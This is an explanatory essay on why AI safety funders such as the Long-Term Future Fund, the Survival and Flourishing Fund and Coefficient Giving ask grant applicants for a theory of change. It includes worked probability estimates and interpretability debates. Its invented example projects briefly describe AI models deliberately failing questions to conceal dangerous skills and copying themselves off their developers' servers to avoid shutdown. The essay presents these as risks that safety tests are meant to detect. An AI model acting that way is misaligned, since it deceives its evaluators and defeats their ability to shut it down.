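# Why AI safety funders ask applicants to state a theory of change

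## What a theory of change is and how funders ask for one

A theory of change spells out, step by step, how the people behind a project expect it to cause the result its funder is paying for. Charities, foundations and aid agencies write them when they plan programmes, raise money or evaluate what they have done. Funders of AI safety work (research, policy work and training meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI) also ask applicants for one. Some of their application forms use "path to impact" or "plan for impact" to mean much the same thing.

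The idea of a theory of change comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether public and charitable programmes work. Carol Weiss, an American evaluation researcher, did much to spread the term in the mid-1990s. Foundations were then funding neighbourhood programmes so complex that evaluators could learn little from a simple before-and-after comparison. Weiss wanted the people running a programme to write down the steps they expected, so that evaluators could check each one.

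### The four parts

Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to found charities, published a guide in 2023 that splits a theory of change into four parts. Activities are what an organisation does. Outputs are what those activities directly produce. Intermediate outcomes are the changes that follow once other people take up the outputs, and impact is the final effect, which is the reason for seeking the intermediate outcomes.

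The guide's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The table compares it with an invented AI safety project, in which two researchers want six months of funding. They would build a test to show whether a language model is hiding a dangerous skill, for instance by deliberately failing questions about how to make a pathogen.

| Part | Bednets | A test for hidden abilities |
|---|---|---|
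| Activities | The charity distributes nets | The researchers train models to conceal a skill, then try out ways of exposing it |
| Outputs | Families have access to nets | A working test, with its code and a paper |
| Intermediate outcomes | Families use the nets; fewer people catch malaria | AI companies run the test before releasing a model; one company finds a concealed skill and adds safeguards |
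| Impact | Fewer people die | A lower chance that a released model helps someone cause a catastrophe |

Most of the difficulty lies between outputs and intermediate outcomes, because the planners no longer control what happens. A charity can make sure a net reaches a family, but the family decides whether to sleep under it. The two researchers can finish and publish their test, but staff at an AI company then have to hear of it, trust it, find time to run it and act on an unwelcome result.

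The two examples differ in the bottom row because researchers can count malaria deaths in places with and without nets, but can't count the AI catastrophes that a test prevented. The last step of an AI safety project therefore rests on argument, however good the evidence for the earlier steps.

### What applicants mistake for a theory of change

The two researchers could write several true and relevant things about their project without giving a theory of change. For example, "We are worried that AI models will deceive the people who test them" is a motive. It may persuade a grantmaker (the person who assesses applications for a funder) that they will keep at the work. But someone with the same worry could spend the money on a podcast, so the motive doesn't show how this particular project would help.

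Naming a topic tells a grantmaker a little more. "Hidden abilities in language models" places the project in a field, as does "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. But a topic doesn't explain how the project is supposed to have an effect. One interpretability researcher may hope to give companies a monitor that catches deception while a model is running. Another may want to settle a scientific question and leave the use of the answer to others. These projects need different people to do different things afterwards, and a grantmaker who knows only the topic cannot tell which one the applicant is proposing.

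A topic counts for more when the funder has chosen it. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months. The invented project would have fitted one of these areas, evaluating whether models can hide dangerous behaviours. Applicants began with an expression of interest of only 300 words. The funder had already done some of the reasoning about why work in these areas might lower risk, but applicants still had to connect their own projects to that reasoning.

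Work plans are easier to mistake for a theory of change, because they are also a sequence of steps. Suppose the researchers write that they will spend two months training models to conceal a skill, three months trying to expose it and one month writing up. A funder needs to know all of this, but the sequence ends with the output. Charity Entrepreneurship gives the example of a research organisation whose unstated model is to review the literature, find insights that seem useful and publish them. Such an organisation could work hard, publish widely cited papers and still make no difference to anyone.

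The guide contrasts this with the diagram of a young research charity from one of its own training programmes, which runs from a research agenda through money moved, new projects and hires to happier lives. Charity Entrepreneurship finds that even this diagram leaves out how the organisations that receive the research come to understand it, value it and then use it to change what they do. The equivalent gap for the hidden-abilities project begins when its six months end.

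The remaining confusion is with a cost-effectiveness estimate, which puts numbers on the steps. Charity Entrepreneurship treats the theory of change as the blueprint for such an estimate: once the steps are on paper, someone can attach a cost to the activities and a size and probability to everything that follows. Take some made-up figures. The project costs $150,000. The test has a 50% chance of working; a working test has a 20% chance of adoption by a company; and an adopted test has a 10% chance of exposing a skill that the company would otherwise have missed. Then

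0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

so the grant buys a 1% chance of exposing a skill that would have gone unnoticed, which works out at $15 million for each such discovery. To get from there to impact, someone would still have to estimate how far one discovery lowers the risk of catastrophe.

In that calculation, the theory of change is the sequence of steps, and the estimate is the figures attached to them. Applicants in AI safety often have a sensible sequence but very little idea of the figures. Figures without a sequence are worse for a grantmaker, who has no way to check a claim of "$15 million per discovery" without the steps behind it.

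Funders can assess a project's theory of change separately from its cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance makes cost-effectiveness a separate criterion and defines it more narrowly than Charity Entrepreneurship does. The funder considers whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals and activities, and counts costs to others, such as the time of outside evaluators.

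### How the funders word the request

In 2023, two funders of AI safety projects, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Lightspeed Grants, asked applicants an identical question. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

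Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had applied to both, quoted the question in her 2023 post *Grant applications and grand narratives*. The question begins with "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" and then covers the project's goal, how the applicant will know whether they have achieved it, and "what is the path to impact?"

The words "on the world" mean that applicants must explain their work's eventual impact, and "path" means they must also give the steps that lead to it. They have to name a sign of success only for their goal, so they can choose something they are able to check. The researchers with the hidden-abilities test, for example, could aim to have two companies use it within a year and then see whether that had happened. They would not have to show that they had averted a catastrophe, because they could never know whether they had.

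EA Funds may have lengthened the question later. A May 2024 test page on Manifund, an online funding platform, has a version that begins with the "specific actions or steps" a project might involve and ends with how the project relates to the fund's goals. The test page is weak evidence of what applicants saw. If the wording was live, applicants had to give a work plan and a theory of change in the same box, which probably didn't help them tell the two apart.

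Neither funder now takes applications under its old name. In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing the fund. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The launch announcement describes the new fund's subjects, grant sizes and tolerance for failure, but has no separate criterion on an applicant's theory of change.

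The team that built the software for Lightspeed Grants moved further from the old question in mid-2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators recommend projects to a group of donors. The first round is expected to total about $20 million. The application has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants may structure the first three answers however they like, and none of the headings is about impact.

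The steps still matter there, because evaluators on the platform rank projects by how effective they expect the money to be, and they can hardly do that without some idea of what a project leads to. But applicants must now decide whether to explain the steps or leave evaluators to work them out. The platform also imported live LTFF applications with the applicants' agreement, so the first pool probably mixed people who had answered a question about their path to impact with people who had not.

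Grantmakers look for a theory of change even when the application form uses another name for it. Tom Barnes, a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund (another of the EA Funds), lists an unclear theory of change among applicants' less obvious mistakes.

Unlike the others, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), or SFF, makes no grants itself. It organises funding rounds and publishes recommendations, which Tallinn and other donors then pay for. Its question sounds like the most demanding. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, required applicants to describe their organisation's "plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" through actions over the next few years, and to explain how the money and the activities it paid for would fit into that plan. The *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) had the same wording.

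That is stronger than the LTFF's question in two ways. The fund set a very distant end point itself, whereas the LTFF let applicants name the effect. It also asked about the whole organisation, which made the question harder for a charity with one good project and no wider plan. Yet the fund wanted only one to three sentences, up to 1,000 characters, and told applicants that a very short explanation was fine if it made sense. A longer attachment, compulsory for charities, covered how their plans related to the fund's mission.

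The old form also encouraged applicants to give percentages for how confident they were that they would spend the money as planned. Oddly, the fund did not ask them to do the same for their plan for impact, which is surely more uncertain.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a single rolling form for charities and companies in its 2026 round. The older form allowed one application per organisation, but a university or other large organisation may now submit several if each comes from a distinct project with its own team, budget and "plan for impact". These applicants now explain the impact of each project rather than of the whole organisation, which is closer to what the LTFF asked. The fund also accepts a wider range of end goals because it has added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

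The LTFF and the SFF put questions to applicants, whereas Coefficient Giving's governance call, which closed in January 2026, contains a published criterion that staff apply to whatever the applicant has written. Staff consider whether the project has a "plausible strategy" for reducing the likelihood or severity of global catastrophic risks from transformative AI, and then whether that theory of change justifies the activities the applicant wants funded. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did.

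"Plausible" is a lower standard than "likely" and much lower than "proven", but the argument must end with a reduced risk of global catastrophe. A project to make hiring software fairer could therefore not qualify even if every step of its argument were sound.

The second half of the criterion is more distinctive, and it helps assessors find a fault they could miss with the LTFF's question. Suppose the two researchers argue convincingly that their test will lower risk once AI companies adopt it, but their budget covers computing time and travel to academic conferences, with nothing for working with the companies. Their strategy is plausible, but the activities in the budget would not carry it out. The SFF asks a similar question about how the money fits the plan, but it has the applicant explain the fit, whereas at Coefficient Giving an assessor judges it.

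The mildest wording comes from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which started in December 2023 with a team that had also made grants for the LTFF. In *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers say they are most excited about projects and people with a clear theory of change, meaning a "concrete vision" of how the work can reduce AI risk. They add that they will still fund projects they consider good enough "even if the case for impact is more vague" or the route less direct.

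This makes a theory of change helpful to an application, whereas under the other wordings every application should have one. The exception would matter to the two researchers if they were a year earlier in their work. They might not yet know whether a model that conceals a skill leaves any trace that a test could detect. They could honestly write only that somebody has to find out before anyone can build a test, and that they cannot yet name the company that would use it. The ARM Fund's grantmakers have already said they might fund work at that stage.

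## Why funders want the steps spelled out

The case for asking applicants for a theory of change rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can observe in time whether a grant lowered the risk of catastrophe, so grantmakers have to judge the reasoning beforehand.
2. Work on a safety topic can achieve nothing, or do harm.
3. The applicant can describe the route from project to result better than a busy grantmaker can.
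4. The answer is evidence of the applicant's judgement.

All four reasons are plausible, but each faces serious objections. Some of the same funders also partly hold a rival view, that funders should pick good people and leave the plans to them.

### Nobody sees the result in time

Nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI safety project prevented, so its funder gets no signal of failure comparable to the customers a company loses when it sells a bad product.

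Grantmakers admit that they have trouble judging their own work. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) tells a new grantmaker that feedback loops seem great but that he doesn't have good ones, and that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience. Linchuan Zhang (2022) wrote *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* after a few months as a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. He thinks that bad grantmakers learn little about how bad they are by spending longer on each grant, and that they have to learn it from senior colleagues or careful studies of past grants.

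Coefficient Giving is more optimistic. In a May 2026 job advertisement for grantmakers, it cites over a decade of watching what impact its AI grants did or didn't have. Even allowing for the source, the claim is reasonable for the middle steps of the chain, because a funder can at least find out whether a company adopted a test.

A funder learns more from those middle steps if someone wrote them down before the results came in. In its 2019 staff guidance, Open Philanthropy encourages grant investigators to make numerical predictions that a colleague can check later, and it uses those predictions when deciding on renewals. For the hidden-abilities project, an investigator might predict a 20% chance that a company uses the test within a year.

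If nobody can observe which projects lowered the risk, nobody can show that projects with well-argued theories of change lower it more than others do, so grantmakers could judge the reasoning badly for years without noticing. Reading the steps can probably still expose a project that plainly won't work, such as a test that no company has any reason to run, but it is much less useful for ranking two projects that both make sense.

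### Safety work can achieve nothing or do harm

EA Funds expects most grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. A project with no route to a large effect can't be one of those successes, so funders have reason to ask applicants what the route is. If all work on a safety topic helped a little, a funder could choose the topic and find competent people without asking.

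Some projects may do more harm than good. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) is a payout report, a public list of grants that here includes the grantmakers' reasons. In it, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and was also a manager of the fund, wrote that going straight into research on the capabilities of current AI generally has negative value, even for people concerned about safety, though he was not certain. The usual worry is that such work brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time to make it safe.

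The hidden-abilities project could itself do harm, because the researchers must first work out how to make a model conceal a dangerous skill. The Long-Term Future Fund said in 2023 that it would refuse any project it expected to do more harm than good, no matter how much money the fund had.

But a theory of change is a poor way to catch harm, because the applicant wants the money and the document describes only how the project could go well. Open Philanthropy has its own staff argue the other side. They must imagine what a smart friend who expected the grant to have no impact would say, present that argument to the decision-makers, and explain why it isn't decisive. The applicant's steps help here because they give staff specific claims to challenge.

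How much scrutiny a project needs also depends on what could go wrong. Stein-Perlman argues that a grantmaker without time to investigate should sometimes fund a project anyway if the worst outcome is wasted money, because the possible gain isn't capped the way the loss is. Habryka applied similar reasoning to a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety. He was comfortable with less checking because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage.

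### The applicant knows the project, the funder knows the field

Grantmakers have very little time for each application. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one of the fund's managers said it had around 1.5 full-time equivalent staff for about 250 grants a year. The fund had received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. At 1,800 working hours a year, that comes to about three hours per application, even if staff did nothing else. In three hours a grantmaker can check an applicant's reasoning about an unfamiliar project, but will struggle to work it out from scratch.

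Zhang doesn't think spending much more time reviewing applications would help. Funders don't need long study to fund the strong ones or reject the weak ones, and most of those in between would turn out, after further work, to be slightly above or below the bar.

The larger funder is short of staff too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. By May 2026 it expected to give around $1 billion to AI work that year, and estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. It said that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

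The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff before it could give more to well-known organisations, since that fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Coefficient Giving replied with general reasons why a group that is doing well may still be short of money, and did not discuss particular organisations. The group may want other donors, may be unable to use more money well enough to meet the funder's standard, or may be waiting in the funder's queue.

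Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, also doubts that evaluators' time is the main bottleneck. He thinks the field has a greater shortage of people who notice important considerations that others have missed. If he is right, applicants' accounts are also useful because funders can learn of overlooked ideas from them.

But a funder often knows things that the applicant doesn't. The two researchers understand how a model might conceal a skill. They may not know that three other groups are building similar tests, or which company is looking for one. Coefficient Giving has been putting more effort into projects that its own staff devise, and it closed a request for proposals (a public call for applications on chosen topics) to free up time for them. Staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the new organisation start, so the funder has already worked out much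 of the theory of change.

Stein-Perlman gives the arithmetic behind this approach. Suppose a project exactly at the funding bar produces one unit of value per dollar. A grantmaker who finds a project ten times as good and moves $1 million to it from one at the bar gains 9 million units. That is 18 times the 500,000 units gained by recognising that an application is 1.5 times as good as the bar and moving the same sum to it.

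EA Funds takes applications from anyone for its new fund because it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. For those projects, only the applicant can write the first draft of the steps in the theory of change.

So the premise is stronger for the steps up to the output than for what happens afterwards, where applicant and funder may both be guessing. For organisations that provide services to others, Open Philanthropy addresses this by asking the intended users whether they would rather receive a grant themselves than see the service funded. A grantmaker could ask safety staff at an AI company a similar question about the hidden-abilities test, and their reply would be better evidence than either side's guess.

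### What the answer shows about the applicant

During a six-month grant, researchers make many decisions that the grantmaker never sees. Suppose the two researchers discover in the second month that their first concealed skill is very easy to expose. They could write up an easy success or look for a harder case that resembles what a company might face. People who have thought about how a company would use the test are more likely to choose the harder case. The applicants' theory of change therefore gives a grantmaker a small sample of how they think.

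A written theory of change can easily give funders the wrong impression of how well an applicant reasons. Stein-Perlman warns grantmakers that much of the information they receive is filtered, and that people will sometimes try to mislead them to get money. An applicant who has read a few successful proposals can imitate their reasoning, while a good researcher may write a clumsy paragraph about impact. Past work and the opinions of colleagues are harder to fake and often more informative.

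### Backing people rather than plans

If the best evidence is about the person, a funder might do better to choose the person and worry less about the plan. Open Philanthropy leans this way in its guidance, where it asks staff to consider whom they are betting on. It assumes that grantees usually know their work much better than the funder does, and says that many of its favourite grants went, without conditions, to people who were already excellent at something the field needed. It wants staff who find themselves steering a grantee towards a project they prefer to ask whether the grantee might know better.

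In the same guidance, Open Philanthropy warns against elaborate theories of change in a funder's own strategy for a whole field. It tries to avoid schemes that work only if its grantees all fit together in highly specific ways, because it thinks it can usually judge each grant fairly accurately on its own. The warning is not a reason to stop asking applicants for a theory of change, since Open Philanthropy still wants staff to ask what need a grant would meet and how it might have no impact.

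In *Key questions about philanthropy, part 3* (2015), GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, hoped to be excited about either the people or the plan when a grant was small, and to assess both thoroughly when it was large. Most LTFF grants were small, averaging about $34,600 in the year to March 2023, so by this standard an impressive applicant could make up for a doubtful plan.

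In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $30,000 to Alexander Turner, then a third-year doctoral student in computer science. Turner was working on impact measures, which are mathematical definitions of how much an AI system changes its surroundings. With a good definition, designers might be able to limit that change, so that a machine built to make paperclips would stop after a few thousand. In the part of his application that the fund published, Turner explained only briefly how his work would lower risk. He believed that a clear understanding of such problems would make good outcomes from AI more likely.

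Habryka recommended the grant even though he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Other researchers he had spoken to shared this doubt. But Turner's way of working impressed him. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, started on open problems before he had finished studying the background, sought criticism early and quickly produced new results. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of that process and not of the research direction.

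Although this grant was mostly a bet on a person, it also depended on other people believing in the plan. Habryka didn't believe in it himself, but he had consulted alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted and who were excited about impact measures. Without their support, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one. He feared that it might draw attention away from better approaches.

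### How much the answer counts

In the system the Long-Term Future Fund described in 2023, one fund manager led the review of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5, with no separate mark for its theory of change. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average exceeded its funding bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023 as money ran short. Managers scored carefully only near the bar, since they mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear it.

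From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund made 263 grants from 878 applications (30%), worth about $9.1 million. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that, over a later 11-month period, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) and paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the managers plan to give away the remaining balance in a final round in late 2026.

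A missing theory of change could get an application rejected at the start. Zhang wrote in 2022 that he wouldn't be surprised if the fund turned away more than half of its applications without a full assessment because they had no plausible story for improving the long-term future. The fund's figures suggest that his guess was too high. Its managers rejected 153 of the 825 later applications (18.5%) at that stage. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, give acceptance rates for January 2022 to April 2023 of 50.0% excluding these early rejections and 37.4% including them, which implies that about a quarter of applicants were rejected early, some presumably for reasons other than a missing theory of change.

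Zhang says that when the fund rejected a project it had seriously considered, the reason was usually the applicant's competence or fit with the project, or the fund's failure to vet them well.

The hardest decisions involved capable people with unconvincing proposals. To show donors what their money would fund, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional cases based on real applications, and Zhang added a description of a common type of application near the funding threshold. In this type, a recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months of funding for a research project. A fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project, but the fund managers are not. The applicant is better than average but not exceptional.

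Zhang put the typical application of this kind slightly below a bar of 2.5 and just above a bar of 2.0. The improvements he listed were all about the applicant, such as a stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent. He did not mention a better explanation of the project's impact, although a more compelling proposal would have taken the application out of this group.

In a later set of cases, from late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund also describes each project together with the applicant's record. In one, a researcher with a full-time job in industry wants $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The fund describes the method and the researcher's publications, but not who would use the result. It says that all the cases were close to its threshold for funding, but not which ones it funded.

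Timing could have mattered as much as their answer for the two researchers with the hidden-abilities test. If they had good records but were vague about who would use the test, they might have averaged 2.3, which would have been enough for funding in the summer of 2022 but not a year later.

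## What separates a strong account from a weak one

An applicant who writes only "this helps alignment" hasn't explained which risk the project would reduce, who would use its output, what those people would do differently, or why they wouldn't have done it anyway. The last point determines the project's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. An excellent test for dangerous behaviour could have almost no counterfactual impact if an AI company was about to build the same one.

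### Rewriting a weak answer

Charity Entrepreneurship's guide has advice for filling these gaps, written mostly with health charities in mind. An invented AI safety project shows how it carries over. An engineer wants money to build a test of whether an AI model can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Her first draft reads:

> Our self-copying test will help alignment.

Charity Entrepreneurship recommends working backwards from the impact to the activities. People who begin with an activity tend to go looking for evidence that it works, whereas people who begin with the problem have to ask what would work best. So the engineer starts again from the harm:

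> A model that copied itself elsewhere could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. Companies will run our test and prevent this.

A grantmaker now knows the risk, but "companies" is vague, and the second sentence combines several events. Charity Entrepreneurship wants each step to name who has to act. "Parents bring children to immunisation camps" is better than "children are brought to immunisation camps", because a planner can then ask why the parents might stay at home. It also wants events listed as separate steps when one can happen without the other. For example, a government may introduce a regulation and never enforce it, or a company may run a test and ignore the result.

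> Before a model gets access to the internet, the company's security staff will run our test. If the model copies itself, they will tell the managers responsible for the release, who will keep the model offline until the staff have fixed the weakness that let it copy itself.

This is much clearer but gives no reason to believe any of it. The guide also recommends stating the evidence or assumption behind each step, and how confident the planner is in it, so that a reader can quickly find the weakest step.

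> Security staff at two companies told us they test for self-copying only on their own servers and have no plans to do more. We are confident that we can build a wider test, but much less sure that either company will run it, since neither has promised to.

The engineer could still go wrong by treating adoption as the goal. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that a charity aiming for the most immunisations may choose a district with good clinics over one where more children are dying. Similarly, the engineer could feel that the project was going well after signing up five small companies whose models are far from being able to copy themselves.

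### Putting figures on the steps

Suppose the engineer attaches some invented probabilities to her account.

| Step | Chance, if all the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The test works | 0.7 |
| A company adopts it | 0.3 |
| It finds something the company would otherwise have missed | 0.2 |
| The company changes a decision | 0.5 |

The chance that the whole sequence happens is

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.021

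or about 2%. If a company agrees in advance to try the test, and this raises the chance of adoption to 0.6, the result doubles to 0.042. Making certain that the test works would raise it only to 0.030. The engineer would therefore do better to spend a spare month finding a user than polishing the code.

Each figure is conditional on the success of the steps before it. The 0.3 is the chance of adoption if the test works, so the chance of adoption at the start of the project is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the engineer put 0.21 in the second row, she would count the risk of a broken test twice and end up with 0.0147.

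A change in one conditional figure can also change another. A company that agrees to try an outsider's test is probably careful and has good tests of its own, so the new test may be less likely to find something the company had missed. If the third figure falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the gain from the agreement disappears and the result is 0.021 again.

A single chain understates a project that could help in several ways. Suppose a government institute might also run the test and persuade a company to change a decision, with a chance of 0.04 once the test works. The original route has a chance of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 once the test works. If the two routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

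0.7 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 0.048

which is more than double the figure for the first route alone. The 0.7 stays outside the brackets because both routes fail if the test does. Other benefits might survive even that: the engineer could learn enough from a failed attempt to be useful on a company's security team. But extra routes are also an easy way to inflate an estimate, and each one needs its own actor and evidence.

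### Research that ends in a report

The engineer's project produces a tool, and it is fairly easy to say who would use one. For research, Coefficient Giving suggested in its AI governance call that applicants ask whether any of the most plausible outcomes would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

A hypothetical study of whether AI companies warn one another about dangerous incidents could affect what a regulator does. If the companies mostly don't, the regulator has a reason to make them report incidents; if they do, officials can spend their time on something else. By contrast, a study that might move an estimate of when AI will match human researchers from one year to the next has a weak theory of change if every government and company would act the same either way.

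A study passes the test if even one of its plausible results would be consequential. A long shot, such as a study with a 2% chance of finding something very important, would fail because its plausible results are inconsequential, even though EA Funds expects its new fund to depend on occasional successes of that kind. Coefficient Giving called the question a useful test but did not make it a requirement.

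The same call encouraged researchers to choose a specific audience, and perhaps a particular place to publish. Naming an audience shows who might use a report, just as naming a user does for a tool. The call also encouraged researchers to indicate whether their answers would be tentative or robust, and to give examples of nearby questions the project would not address.

### A new laboratory at Cambridge

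Funders rarely publish enough of their reasoning for anyone to check it against tests like these. One exception appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *May 2021* (2021), where fund manager Adam Gleave explains a $200,000 grant to David Krueger. Krueger had just joined the faculty at Cambridge and wanted to pay doctoral students and buy computing power for a new AI safety lab.

Gleave saw three ways Krueger's laboratory could help. The most direct was to let students who already cared about safety work on it, since many of them were ending up in laboratories that studied something else. He had advised prospective students to prioritise a programme's quality over the freedom to choose important topics, and he hoped laboratories like Krueger's would offer them both.

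He also expected the students to graduate better prepared. He estimated that each would save six months to a year of reading the literature and clarifying their thinking about safety after graduating.

The third route was possibly the largest, and it was one of the least certain. Many people in AI safety had come to the field through effective altruism, which left out most of the world's AI researchers. A laboratory at a leading university could recruit students who had barely heard of the field, and might change the minds of senior colleagues.

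Gleave had evidence for some of the steps. He looked through a list of prospective students and found several who seemed strong. A student in the department confirmed that computing power was short, with about two GPUs per student. On counterfactual impact, Gleave noted that international students had few other sources of money, and that most of those had closed for the year before Krueger received his job offer.

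The estimate of time saved has no source, but it is specific enough to check by asking graduates and to compare roughly with the grant's cost. Elsewhere in the payout report, Gleave says he would weakly favour paying $100 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time. At 1,800 working hours a year, six months to a year of that time would be worth $90,000 to $180,000, so two or three students could justify the whole grant. Gleave doesn't make this calculation, and it overstates the grant's value because the benefit comes years later and counts only for students who would otherwise have trained somewhere less suitable.

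Gleave's account is unusually good because he names a condition that would weaken it. The laboratory was valuable partly because the field had too few people to supervise newcomers. More senior safety researchers were graduating and wanted faculty jobs, while growth in the number of doctoral candidates seemed to him to be slowing. If supervision became plentiful, the laboratory might matter much less than he expected. He therefore asked whether the grant was worth making for its short-term benefits alone, and concluded that it "(barely)" was.

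But his reasoning goes only as far as producing more and better safety researchers. He lists Krueger's technical work but doesn't say which danger the students' research would reduce. That may be reasonable for a laboratory whose students had not yet chosen their topics, but someone sceptical of the whole field would find no reason in the write-up to change their mind.

### When the value lies in the people

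Krueger's laboratory would produce papers, but most of the benefits Gleave described would come through people. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argues for judging much of AI governance research this way. In his two-stage model, somebody, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, will eventually make an important decision about AI. Research done beforehand supplies "assets" that help that person decide well, such as technical solutions, trusted advisers or a shared view of the risks.

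Dafoe's "product model" treats the written answers as the value of research. The model suits work on a vaccine, where everyone knows what a good result would look like. His "field-building model" holds that most of the value comes from researchers becoming more competent, gaining credibility and contacts, and training younger colleagues. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He attributes a larger share of the value of AI safety research to the product, but still less than half.

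Dafoe argues mainly from history. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for international control. But the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, the details of bomb-making, Soviet-American bargaining and the personalities of a few officials, none of which a plan from 1913 could have covered. Governments needed experts who could adapt what they knew and whom leaders would listen to. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead to fail in the same way, although the people who try to write one will learn a lot.

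Applicants who offer expertise as the benefit can't name the decision it will inform, but they can still say who will gain which skills, why those skills are scarce, and how the people who have them will come to advise someone with power. A research centre could point to where its earlier fellows now work. Without such detail, this argument could easily excuse a vague application, because almost any research makes somebody more expert. The 80% figure deserves some caution, since Dafoe gives no derivation for it and was running a centre that trained such researchers.

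Dafoe also says his argument weakens, and the product model fits better, as a problem becomes clearer, becomes urgent and calls for a written solution. Five years later, Coefficient Giving's governance call invited policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement, alongside training and mentorship programmes. If an applicant offers to draft such a proposal, assessors are likely to ask who will use it.

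### How interpretability's path changed

Interpretability researchers have argued about their theory of change in public for years, and two leading teams have revised theirs. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for how understanding the inside of a model might reduce the risk from AI. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the list in one to three hours. In one argument, developers inspect a finished model for signs of deception before releasing it. In another, evidence of deception inside a model persuades the whole field to slow down. In one entry, Nanda asks whether anyone needs a theory of impact, since understanding these systems would almost certainly help.

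A small discussion group scored the arguments out of ten. It ranked help for other alignment research first and checking for deception second, though Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously. The group's disagreements about who should use the research, and when, are more interesting. Nanda liked the idea of inspecting a finished model, but doubted that developers could use the same tools during training, because training might teach the model to defeat them, while others thought the reverse.

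The best-known attack on the list came a year later, in Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie went through nearly every entry and often concluded that interpretability was "not the most direct way" to the result. Companies already checked their models by questioning them and reading the answers, and policy work would be a better way to get rival developers to cooperate, Segerie argued. The engineer with the self-copying test should also compare her approach with the alternatives. Even if every step of her account is sound, someone else may have an easier way to keep a dangerous model offline.

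Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought interpretability research was pursuing too many goals at once, and that its discoveries could help companies build more powerful models. Researchers should therefore explain why the benefits of their work outweigh the harm, rather than only list the benefits.

He also borrowed an objection from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, to the plan of inspecting finished models. If the model is safe, the inspection changes nothing. If it is deadly, its developer withholds it, but a less careful company releases a similar one. The plan's weak point is that it covers the company inspecting its own model but leaves out that company's competitors.

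Shah nevertheless defended the research in a reply to Segerie. He saw it mainly as a way to create new abilities that other safety methods could use. For example, if a tool could show what a model was "thinking about" as it answered, two models debating a question could challenge each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He didn't usually work back from such uses to decide what to do each day, because he found it very hard to predict which abilities would emerge. Nanda later came to a similar view, preferring to keep several routes in mind rather than plan backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

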